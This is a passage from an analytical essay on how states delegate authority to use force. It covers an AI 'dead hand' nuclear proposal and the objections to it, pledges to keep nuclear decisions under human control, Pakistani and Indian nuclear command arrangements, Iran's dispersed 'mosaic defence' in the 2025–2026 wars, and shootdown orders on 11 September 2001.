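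### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked on nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between an attack's detection and its arrival so much that a president might have no time to decide. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose a response from those leaders had selected in advance, and direct American forces to carry it out.

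The resemblance to Perimeter is misleading because Perimeter was supposed to let leaders wait until nuclear weapons had exploded and contact was lost, while a system that must respond before an attack lands has to act on warning. The main safety argument for Perimeter therefore doesn't apply to such a system, and a false alarm becomes much more dangerous.

Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use the technology. American missile submarines at sea could retaliate after a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president might have very little time, but more survivable communications and a clear line of succession would address that without letting a computer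 start a war.

Past false alarms are another reason for caution. In June 1980 a computer fault made American warning displays show nonexistent Soviet missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that duty officers at the lower-level centres had one set of displays that received data directly from some of the sensors and another that showed analysis by NORAD, the North American air defence command. If anything suggested a threat, four centres would hold a conference call. A fault in one channel could therefore show up as a disagreement with another. Engineers could program a computer to make the same comparison, but only for faults they had thought of, whereas an officer can suspect an error when the apparent attack makes no sense.

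### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have since promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in how much they cover:

| Who made it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
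| President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China | November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| United States Congress, in the annual defence law | December 2024 | Artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions |

The 2022 promise is the broadest because it also covers the information that leaders rely on. Letting a computer alone decide whether an attack was under way would break that promise, even if a president then gave the order. This might still be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, which mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

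None of these promises requires central approval. A British commander who opens a letter and fires is a person in control, and so is a duty officer in Perimeter's bunker if he is free to refuse. The promises rule out a machine that decides alone, but each government can still choose which person decides and how far down the chain of command that person is.

As of October 2026, no treaty had made these promises binding. Biden's statement with Xi binds his successor only politically. The American law remains in force, but Congress can change it and it applies to no other country. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping its word, because command systems are among the most secret things a state has. Russia, the one country known to have built something like Perimeter, has made no comparable public promise.

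## India, Pakistan and the timing of nuclear delegation

Britain's letters and the Soviet Perimeter system were plans for the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Pakistan is prepared to use nuclear weapons first to stop an invasion, because it fears losing a conventional war to India, which has a much larger military budget. Its officers may therefore need usable weapons before any nuclear attack, while their country's leaders are still alive. India plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so it can wait longer before giving its officers control of them.

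### When states give up the ability to fire

All nuclear states must eventually give their crews the ability to fire. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) argues that when a state is likely to do so depends on what it wants its weapons for and how much it trusts its communications.

During the Cold War, the United States gave its forces much of the ability to launch nuclear weapons without central approval, even in peacetime, and Britain still gives this ability to its submarine crews. A state may do this because it trusts its crews and procedures, or because it expects its communications to fail as soon as fighting starts. Narang suspects that Pakistan briefly did it for the second reason after its nuclear tests of 1998 and during the Kargil War with India the next year. He thinks Pakistan and North Korea would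 now probably delegate early in a crisis.

Israel in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s would have waited until the middle of a war to delegate control of their nuclear weapons. They meant to use the weapons mainly to frighten the United States into helping them, and a test or visible preparations might have been enough for that. China appears to wait longest. It reportedly practises attaching warheads to missiles in exercises that assume it has already suffered a nuclear attack. Waiting that long requires communications that would survive such an attack, which many states cannot afford.

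The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux, in *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), reduces these possibilities to three types. He sorts states by their administrative controls (who is able to order a launch), physical controls (whether the weapons are in one piece) and technical controls (locks):

| Type | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Warheads in peacetime | Locks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
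| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled and attached to missiles or aircraft | Few or none | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Separated, but close by | Commanders can bypass them | Unintended escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Separated and dispersed | Extensive | Decapitation |

These types describe ability, not authority.

In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux also tries to predict which type a country will choose. A stronger army next door pushes a government to delegate, while fear of a coup or rebellion pushes it to keep control. Pakistan faces both pressures, so it compromises by delegating early in a crisis. Where a country faces neither, the result depends on how much independence its armed forces usually have, which is a lot in Britain and very little in India.

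Narang reports that the theory fits nine of ten cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because much of what the theory predicts is secret. He admits that analysts, himself included, have often inferred a country's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy.

### Why early delegation is dangerous

An enemy cannot be sure that attaching warheads to missiles and handing them to army units is purely defensive, so it has a reason to strike before the weapons are ready. These steps also give officers much more influence over nuclear decisions, just when political leaders may be looking for a way to end the crisis. Arceneaux adds that both sides are then short of information and likely to misread each other. He concludes that even approaching a country's red line is dangerous, since its government may prepare its weapons before anyone crosses it.

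Narang points out that if a state keeps its weapons in pieces for decades, the units that receive them in a crisis may also have little experience handling them. A state that delegates in peacetime runs some risk of an accident every day, but its crews get more practice and it makes no sudden change that an enemy could misread.

### Pakistan's battlefield weapons

Nasr is a Pakistani missile with a range of roughly 60 to 70 kilometres, designed to carry a small nuclear warhead against an invading army. Pakistan built it in response to an Indian plan called Cold Start. Under that plan, if India blamed Pakistan for a terrorist attack, Indian forces would quickly seize a limited piece of territory and trade it for concessions. Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, from 2000 to 2013. He said in 2015 that some Indians had seen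 "space for conventional war" despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that Nasr was meant to close that gap.

A missile with such a short range has to be near the front, where the enemy may overrun it or cut it off from headquarters. Narang therefore assumes that once Nasr units leave their bases with assembled weapons, they will be physically able to fire them. They would still be under orders to get approval first from the National Command Authority, the body that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. But if they lost contact with it, he writes, Pakistan might have ten red lines instead of one, because every brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the country's existence.

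Suppose there were ten such brigadiers, each with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it did. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 40%. It would be somewhat lower if the same rumours and training led them to err together.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, told Arceneaux that India would need one to two weeks of fighting to break through decisively. If he is right, Pakistan's government would usually have days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The case for delegating early then depends less on a shortage of time than on the danger that communications will fail or that Indian troops will reach a particular battery much sooner.

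Pakistan would also have to decide early whether to delegate to submarine crews, but for a different reason. Sending a submarine to sea with nuclear weapons would probably give its crew the ability to fire them, but waiting might give India time to gather its anti-submarine forces outside Pakistan's two ports.

### How far Pakistan's central control extends

Pakistani officials say control of the weapons is central and secure. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and every step towards using a weapon requires two or three people. According to Kidwai, the weapons have locks that open only with a twelve-character code. Pakistan turned down American locks because it feared they might contain a hidden way for the United States to disable the weapons, so it designed its own.

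Analysts generally accept that control is tight in peacetime. They believe Pakistan keeps its warheads partly disassembled and separate from the missiles. But they also think the components are at most about ten kilometres apart, and perhaps at a single site, so the army could assemble them quickly.

The doubts about wartime control come largely from retired officers. Mahmud Durrani, a general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that bases hold the codes and that junior officers there can assemble them on their commanders' orders. Khan wrote in 2003 that the units holding the weapons must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch without orders from the National Command Authority. Arceneaux and several other analysts conclude that technical teams on the bases could probably bypass the locks.

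This is a reasonable inference, but Durrani and Khan made these remarks years before Pakistan first tested Nasr in 2011, and Khan may have been describing what the force needed, not what it had. Pakistan also has reasons to encourage both impressions. Assurances of central control calm foreign governments that fear extremists could steal a weapon, while hints that field units could fire on their own worry India. Neither kind of statement is strong evidence of what would happen in a war.

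### Who decides in Pakistan since 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. On the last day Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. If the announcement was a nuclear warning, it came from the centre. India did not send its army across the border, so the fighting did not show what Nasr commanders would do during an invasion.

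Pakistan has since reorganised its high command. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post held by Field Marshal Asim Munir, who also heads the army. It also created a National Strategic Command to bring the strategic forces of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reports the appointment of its first commander in July. The prime minister appoints the commander, but on Munir's recommendation.

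On 20 August 2026, Pakistan's parliament gave Munir's office operational command of all three services and amended the law on the National Command Authority. Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026) quotes the law minister calling the legislation technical.

Press accounts disagree about how much authority over nuclear weapons the prime minister still has. Indian Defense News' *Pakistan’s National Strategic Command Places Nuclear Control Under Asim Munir* (2026), which relays a report by the Indian broadcaster News18, claims that he now has only an "informational role". But Outlook India's *Asim Munir’s Expanding Power In Pakistan* states that the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, still makes the final decision on using nuclear weapons. The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military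 Order in Pakistan* (2026), written before the August amendment, agrees and expected Munir to become the authority's deputy chairman. The Outlook India and Quint articles are probably right about the law.

The law may not determine who controls nuclear use in practice, because the army has dominated the nuclear programme since General Zia ul-Haq's coup in 1977. Benazir Bhutto had to promise not to change nuclear policy before she could become prime minister in 1988. Well before the reorganisation, Arceneaux had concluded that military commanders held the real authority over nuclear use, although civilians held it legally. The central control that Pakistani officials promise may therefore mean control by army headquarters.

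These changes concern the top of the hierarchy, not what a brigadier could do if he lost contact with it. A unified headquarters might stay in closer contact with scattered units, but it would also be an attractive target for a decapitation strike.

### India's civilians and its sealed missiles

In India only the prime minister, or a designated successor if the prime minister dies, can order the use of nuclear weapons. Arceneaux describes four steps towards readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office has to approve each one.

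Until at least the mid-2000s, India divided the parts of its nuclear weapons among separate organisations. The Department of Atomic Energy held the nuclear cores, a defence research agency held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. No general could have assembled a weapon without the help of the two civilian organisations. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that civilian leaders feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the military too much political power. Verghese Koithara, another retired admiral, has written that no other nuclear state ever kept its military at such a distance.

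India increasingly relies on missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads already attached, including all its submarine missiles. Because these warheads are no longer stored apart from the missiles, central control has to rest on codes and procedures. Indian officials and retired officers told Arceneaux that technical locks exist and are important, but the details are secret. Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, assured him that civilian oversight remained a "guiding principle". Arceneaux accepts this and expects India's control to stay assertive.

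Narang is less sure, and thinks India may send submarine crews to sea already able to fire, even while it keeps tight control of missiles on land. He also sees signs that India might delegate earlier than it used to, so it could destroy Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan fired them.

Whether India has delegated control of its submarines' nuclear weapons depends on where it keeps the codes. As in the British case, an attack could destroy codes kept on shore, but if the codes are on board, India must rely on the crew to obey orders. India has not disclosed which it chose, so it is an inference to say either that its control remains assertive or that it has delegated.

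### Whether visible delegation deters an invasion

Narang acknowledges that the danger of early delegation may help Pakistan. An Indian government might expect Pakistan's leaders to back down once a war began, but it could not count on every brigadier to do the same. This is a version of Schelling's point about the value of giving up control.

The record since 1998 gives this argument only limited support. India has not invaded Pakistan, but it may have had other reasons not to, including the losses it would suffer in a conventional war. Nasr did not prevent India from striking air bases inside Pakistan in 2025, so at most it deters a ground invasion.

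Visible delegation could also provoke the attack that Pakistan fears. Balraj Nagal, who commanded India's nuclear forces from 2008 to 2010, has suggested that India would try to disrupt Pakistan's nuclear communications in a war. If Pakistani officers may launch when they lose contact, cutting those communications would leave the decision to isolated commanders under fire.

Pakistan can get much of the deterrent benefit without taking most of the risk. India only has to believe that an invasion would put nuclear weapons in the hands of field commanders, whereas the danger of a mistaken launch begins when Pakistan actually hands them over. The safest approach would be to make the threat openly and then delegate as late as possible. Narang thinks Pakistan might hold Nasr batteries in secure places until deep into a war. But if Pakistan waited too long, the weapons might never reach the front,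 and if India expected it to wait, the threat would be a weaker deterrent.

Arceneaux would prefer agreements limiting short-range nuclear weapons, to remove the pressure to delegate early. He considers them unlikely, because countries that face stronger armies may think they need these weapons. He was writing about Russia and North Korea, but the same obstacle applies to Pakistan.

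## Iran's provincial commands in the wars of 2025 and 2026

No invasion has tested how Pakistan's field commanders would act if they were cut off. Iran's commanders had to fight without their leaders in 2026, though with conventional missiles and drones. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and several top officers on the first day of the war. Iran's forces kept firing for more than five weeks and hit at least one country that the government claimed it had not chosen to attack.

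### A plan for resisting an invasion

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, protects the country's Islamic political system. In 2005 it announced a doctrine called mosaic defence. Connell explains in *Iran's Military Doctrine* that the Guards reorganised into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces. Local commanders got more freedom to deal with foreign and domestic threats, and an enemy could no longer paralyse the whole force by destroying its headquarters. Kasra Aarabi, a researcher on the Guards, told Reuters that Iranian planners had watched that happen to Iraq in 2003 (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

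According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), each provincial command has its own intelligence, weapons and command system and can call up the Basij, a volunteer militia. Mohan's *Mosaic Defence* (2026) adds that the commands hold stocks of missiles and drones and belong to about ten regional headquarters.

The doctrine was a plan for guerrilla war. The regular army would meet an invader first, and the Guards would then lead the resistance, with hidden cells attacking the enemy's supply lines as these stretched into the interior. Delegation suits this kind of fighting for the same reasons that support mission command.

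But in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked from the air, and Iran responded by firing at targets in other countries. A provincial officer who knows the local terrain well may not know which foreign government is trying to arrange a truce. Connell had warned in about 2010 that decentralising the Guards could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf.

The provincial commanders also probably did not fire most of the missiles. Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) describes 31 units that can each launch missiles and drones without waiting for approval. But Carl (2025), in *The Iranian Armed Forces*, counts 32 provincial units and places them in the Guards' Ground Forces, while a separate service, the Aerospace Force, operates most of the missiles and drones. NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) also treats the Aerospace Force as the service in charge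 of the ballistic missiles. These descriptions are compatible if the provincial units hold mainly short-range weapons. In that case, the attacks on distant countries depended on how much authority the Aerospace Force had given its own missile units, and much less is public about that.

Iran has not published the general instructions that its units received before the war, so it is unclear whether commanders could always fire on their own judgment or only after losing contact. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist, told RFE/RL in *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that provincial commanders have the power to make decisions, so their forces can keep functioning when Tehran is cut off. That leaves open what they may do while Tehran can still be reached. The difference matters because, as in the earlier worked example, a permission that applies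 only after contact fails carries much less risk than one that always applies.

### Why Iran's command held up better in 2026

Israel attacked before dawn on 13 June 2025. Its strikes killed the heads of Iran's general staff and its wartime operations headquarters, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and the chief of the Guards' Aerospace Force. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) counts twelve waves of Iranian attacks before the fighting ended on 24 June, with between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones. The attacks became less coordinated and less effective as the war went on.

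Iran's leadership suffered even worse losses on 28 February 2026. Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the Guards' new commander all died that day, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. Iran still kept up attacks on Israel, American bases and the Gulf states.

Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi claimed that Iran began to retaliate in less than 12 hours in 2025 and "even faster" in 2026. Carvalho and Rego date the first Iranian response in 2025 to the night of 13 June, more than 12 hours after the Israeli attack, so Araghchi may have been counting drones that Iran launched before its first missiles. The security scholar Omar Ashour, in Middle East Eye's *Iran's way of warfare is being tested to its limits* (2026), puts Iran's retaliation "within minutes-to-hours" of losing senior leaders. The claim that Iran reacted faster in 2026 is plausible, but it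 rests mainly on Araghchi's word, because neither he nor Ashour gives exact times for both wars.

| | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Iran did not expect the attack | A large American build-up was visible |
| Preparation for losing leaders | Long-standing provincial structure | The same structure, with authority delegated further down and successors named |
| First retaliation, by Araghchi's account | Less than 12 hours | "Even faster" |
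| Main targets | Israel | Israel, American bases, Gulf states and shipping |
| Pattern of fire | Less coordinated over time | Sustained, but increasingly sporadic |
| End of the fighting | Last wave minutes before the truce | Attacks continued after the truce began |

The provincial commands existed in both wars, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference between them. Carvalho and Rego think that Iran fully implemented mosaic defence only in 2026, after learning from the chaos of 2025. Reuters reported that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack, and a deputy defence minister said that every figure in the command structure had named successors spanning three ranks. These preparations are a more likely cause than the provincial structure, which was nearly twenty years old.

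Iran also had more missiles to fire. By the Israeli military's count, it had rebuilt its stock to roughly 2,500 by the start of the second war. Israel destroyed launchers, radars and depots in 2025, and Carvalho and Rego accept that these losses may explain some of the disorder they attribute to the deaths of commanders.

The choice of targets also made coordination less important. Missiles aimed at Israel are more likely to get through its several layers of defence if many arrive together, which requires units to coordinate. A small unit can send a few drones at an oil terminal across the Gulf without help, so officers who could no longer organise a large salvo could still do serious damage in 2026. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center made a similar distinction during the war, predicting that dispersed units would be harder to find but would not achieve "critical mass".

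Even with these advantages, Iran's fire deteriorated. Mohan cites analysts who saw a change from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches. Delegation can keep a force fighting after its leaders die, but it cannot replace launchers, and Shuker and Milburn (2026) estimate in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran had about 100 working launchers by July, down from about 480. They put its missile stock at between 1,000 and 1,200 by the same month.

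Iran's central command had not disappeared either. Within five days of the first strikes, a security official close to the Guards told Reuters that their new head, Ahmad Vahidi, was at every high-level meeting. Delegation may have mattered most in the first hours or days, before new leaders took over. The two wars are good evidence that killing commanders does not always stop a prepared force, but they can't show how much of Iran's resilience came from letting subordinates decide.

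Mosaic defence also failed to prevent a decapitation strike. Unlike Eisenhower's instructions, it was public, and Western analysts had written about it for more than a decade. The attackers may have doubted that it would work after what happened in 2025. They may instead have expected Iran to retaliate and decided they could bear it, since the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Either reason would fit the earlier argument about deterrence.

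### The strike on Oman

In the first two days of the war, an attack hit the Omani port of Duqm. Oman was mediating between Iran and the United States, so Iran had good reason to leave it alone. Araghchi told Al Jazeera that what happened there "was not our choice" (Mishra, *‘Not our choice’*). He said that Iran's military units were now independent and "somehow isolated", and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

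Later accounts make this sound more definite than it was. Mohan quotes Araghchi as saying that the units "could not be reached directly". Mishra's quotations from the interview lack those words but include a statement that the leadership had already told the forces to be careful about the targets they chose. If that was true, some messages were getting through. Araghchi also said "it is not our choice" about events in the whole region, for which he blamed the United States and Israel. He could have been admitting a loss of control over one unit or refusing blame for the war.

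The unit that fired may have obeyed its instructions. Oman has let American warships use Duqm since 2019. If units were instructed to attack ports that American forces used, an officer could have picked Duqm in good faith, without knowing or caring that Oman was a mediator. The mistake would then be in the wording of the instructions, and better discipline would not have prevented it.

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries. Attacks on them continued, but his apology was not an order to stop. Carl points out that the president has no place in the military chain of command, which the supreme leader heads. Iran's constitution does give the president a seat on the council that takes over temporarily when a supreme leader dies, so Pezeshkian may have had more formal standing that week than usual, but this evidently did not let him stop the attacks.

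### Lost control, a divided leadership or deniability

If Tehran had lost control of its units, isolated officers would have been choosing targets without guidance or missing the ones they aimed at. After five days, Aarabi saw signs of this in what he called increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf monarchies. Analysts told RFE/RL that uncoordinated launches and navigation errors could help explain hits on hotels and shopping malls.

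The attacks as a whole look too purposeful for this to be the main explanation. Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran struck the Gulf states to show them the consequences of supporting the American campaign. After Iran hit an oil terminal in the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia closed their airspace to American military aircraft. Shuker and Milburn wrote after the war and may see more design in Iran's actions than there was, but the closures are the result Iran would have wanted from such a strategy.

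Oman's later experience supports the same conclusion. Iran attacked Oman less than any other Gulf state between 28 February and 15 April, according to ACLED (2026), an organisation that records armed conflict, and Oman kept its channels to Tehran open. Units that fired at whatever they could reach would have been less likely to spare Oman, although it also hosts fewer American forces than some of its neighbours. The strike on Duqm was therefore probably a real mistake in a mostly deliberate campaign.

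A divided leadership more easily explains the attacks after Pezeshkian's televised apology. The officers who kept firing may have been obeying the Guards' commanders, who did not intend to carry out the president's wishes. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) concludes that the Guards had consolidated control over Iranian decisions, that Vahidi may have effectively controlled the negotiations throughout the war, and that the officials who met the Americans could not set Iran's position themselves. This would mean that the officers had central approval, but from the Guards' commanders rather than the president.

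Deniability could also have made delegation attractive. If everyone knows that units act alone, a government can order an attack and then blame a subordinate. Turkey, a NATO member, said on 4 March that it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport. In both cases the head of Iran's armed forces issued an unusually direct denial. But a government would also disown a mistaken strike, so the denials are consistent with either an accident or an ordered attack.

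Deniability makes little sense as a motive for most of the attacks on the Gulf states. If Iran wanted those governments to withdraw their support from the United States, they had to know who was attacking them and why. Deniability is more useful against a country that Iran wants to frighten without starting a quarrel, and Turkey might be an example. Only the instructions themselves, or orders sent during the war, could show whether anybody in Tehran chose to fire toward Turkey.

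### Whether the units stopped when told to

Iran and the United States announced a two-week ceasefire on the night of 7 April. The next morning Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE reported attacks, according to ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Iran Secures Cessation of US Attacks* (2026) lists a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east–west oil pipeline among that day's targets.

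Iran had warned that news of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). American and Israeli strikes had damaged the command network, and there was an internet blackout. But ACLED describes the attacks as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan island, which suggests that whoever ordered them was following the news. An Associated Press report relayed in Rediff's *Iran Continues To Fire Missiles Against Israel, UAE* (2026) said at the time that it was unclear whether the Guards endorsed the ceasefire at all. Some of the fire also came from allied militias in Iraq, according to Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026), and Iran controlled them less directly than its own forces.

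Events over the following months help to distinguish these explanations. If units were firing because they had not heard about the ceasefire, the attacks should have died away as word spread, whatever the politicians were doing. If Iran's leaders were ordering the attacks, the timing of the attacks should have followed political events.

The heavy bombardment did stop. On 5 May General Dan Caine, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that since the ceasefire Iran had fired on commercial ships nine times, seized two container ships, and attacked American forces more than ten times. Jewish Insider's *Iran ceasefire not over, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says* (2026) quotes him as calling all this "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations". If "more than ten" means about fifteen, that is roughly one incident a day. During the war, Saudi Arabia and the UAE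 alone had faced thousands of missiles and drones in less than six weeks, or dozens a day. Most of Iran's dispersed units must therefore have received an order to stop and obeyed it.

The attacks that continued mostly followed events. ISW thinks the Guards fired on several ships on 18 April partly to gain leverage. On 4 May, after President Trump announced an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran launched missiles and drones towards the UAE. Bloomberg Government's *US-Iran Ceasefire Holds After Hormuz Clashes and UAE Strikes* (2026) calls this the worst flare-up since the ceasefire began, but relative calm had returned by the next morning. A unit cut off from central command would have been unlikely to start and stop with this timing.

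In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but according to Shuker and Milburn, Iran kept striking. Its officers had known, or could have known, of the ceasefire for two months by then. Mohan, writing in September, still thinks that a force that is hard to disable by killing its leaders is also hard for its own government to stop. This is a persuasive explanation for attacks in the first day or two after 7 April, but the later ones look more like policy.

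### Recalling authority in the middle of a war

The delay of 8 April was still dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that day that if Iran had refused American terms, the next targets would have been its power plants, bridges and oil infrastructure. An officer who had missed the news could have given the United States a reason to resume the war and attack those targets.

The Guards could issue their general instructions over working communications before the war, but to cancel them they had to use a network that the enemy had been bombing for over five weeks. Under mosaic defence, a unit that loses its link can keep firing, whereas ordinary central approval would stop it. Eisenhower's commanders lost their authority once they could reach the president, but that limit would not restrain an officer who remains out of contact.

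One remedy would be for a commander's authority to expire after, say, a week without contact, so that stray units would eventually stop fighting. But an enemy could then stop them by keeping their links cut for a week, which is what mosaic defence exists to prevent. A shorter limit would make a ceasefire easier to keep but would also give the enemy more to gain from a decapitation strike. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) raises the related problem that units acting on pre-delegated authority can go on fighting without any coherent idea of how the war should end.

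The attacker has a similar problem. The United States weakened Iran's attacks by destroying its communications, but this also made it harder for an order to stop to reach Iranian units. Hegseth acknowledged this in the briefing published as the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, saying that Iranian units "can't really talk and coordinate" and might still "shoot here and there". He had an obvious interest in portraying Iran's command as broken, but his statement also made it easier for his own government to overlook a few launches.

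That tolerance probably helped the ceasefire survive, since neither side had to treat every stray missile as a decision to resume the war. In May Hegseth said Trump would decide whether Iran's actions violated the ceasefire, and urged Iran to stay below that threshold. But the same tolerance lets a government order attacks small enough to pass as the work of an isolated unit. After 8 April, delegation may have helped Iran's leaders more as an excuse for such attacks than as a way of fighting.

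Iran has since been rebuilding its central command. Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader in March, made six military appointments in 48 hours in early August to fill gaps left by the war. Sleiman (2026), in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, identifies a small group of hardline Guards figures as the new core of Iranian decision-making, including Mohammad Ali Jafari, the general who designed mosaic defence.

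## Shooting down a hijacked airliner: the United States and Germany

Iran's dispersed units had general instructions but poor contact with their capital. By contrast, controllers could reach the American fighter pilots over Washington on 11 September 2001 by radio, but nobody had told the pilots that the threat came from hijacked airliners, or what to do about one.

### The morning of 11 September 2001

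Nineteen men hijacked four airliners that morning to use them as missiles. The job of stopping them fell to the northeastern sector of the air defence command, NORAD. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, the sector could call on two bases, each with one pair of fighters ready to fly. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the Commission's report, gives this sequence of events:

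| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the North Tower of the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the South Tower |
| 9:28 | Hijackers probably take over United 93 |
| 9:36 | Air traffic controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested fighters for United 93 |
| 9:37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
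| 10:07 | The air defence sector first hears of the United 93 hijacking |
| Shortly after 10:10 | The sector tells its pilots over Washington that they may not shoot |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft reported to be 80 miles away |
| 10:18–10:20 | President George W. Bush confirms the authorisation by telephone |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the sector |
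| 10:42 | Fighters take off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to shoot on their own judgment |

The aircraft Cheney thought he was dealing with was United 93, which had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. The Secret Service was apparently following a display of the flight's projected path, not its actual position.

It is also unclear whether Cheney had the authority to give the order. Orders to use force normally go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the military commander, and the vice president is not in that chain. Cheney said that Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call, and Bush remembered such a conversation. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of the call, but noted that records were incomplete. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide who had heard nothing about such a conversation, suggested that Cheney ring the president to confirm.

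The order then reached the sector but not the pilots. The sector's staff learned from the 10:31 message that they could shoot down suspicious aircraft that did not respond. Their commander later explained that he did not pass the order on because he did not know its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' only instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail. Their leader, who could see the Pentagon burning, suspected a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already brought down a couple of aircraft, but the pilots had not received the order or shot anything down.

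The officers' hesitation did no harm and may have prevented a mistaken shootdown. No hijacked aircraft was in the air after 10:03, so any aircraft the pilots shot down after that would have been one that was not hijacked. At 10:33 the White House passed on Cheney's instruction to "take out" an aircraft five miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

But the same delay would have been fatal if United 93's passengers had not fought back. The Commission estimates that the plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. Permission to shoot did not reach the sector until 10:31. NORAD's commanders might have ordered a shot without permission, but the Commission thinks this unlikely.

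### What subordinates did without asking

Several people that morning acted before getting approval. When the sector's battle commander wanted to launch fighters after the first hijacking, General Larry Arnold told him to go ahead and they would get permission later, according to Fox News' *summary of flights hijacked on 9 11*. At 9:25 the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. The centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, later ordered every aircraft in the country to land, which nobody had done before, and about 4,500 did so safely. These were sensible decisions to make without approval, because fighters can return to base and airliners can take off again.

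Asking the military for help was just as reversible, but the FAA reserved that decision for senior officials. At 9:36, the controllers in Cleveland offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command centre told them that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, it asked headquarters again and was told that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters made the request. Because of this rule, the FAA lost the 27 minutes between the controllers' offer and the crash. The worst outcome the rule guarded against was an unnecessary flight by a pair of fighters.

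### The fighters from Andrews

A second group of fighters, from the District of Columbia Air National Guard at Andrews, just outside Washington, flew under very different instructions. Their commander, General David Wherley, had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted aircraft over the city, so he called the agency himself. An agent relayed orders to him by phone from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. The fighters were to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot.

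Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning. By 10:45 one group of pilots over Washington had no permission to shoot, while the leader of another could destroy an airliner on his own judgment. The decision had passed from the White House to that pilot through a chain of telephone calls outside the military command, without anyone having planned it.

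### Delegation to named generals

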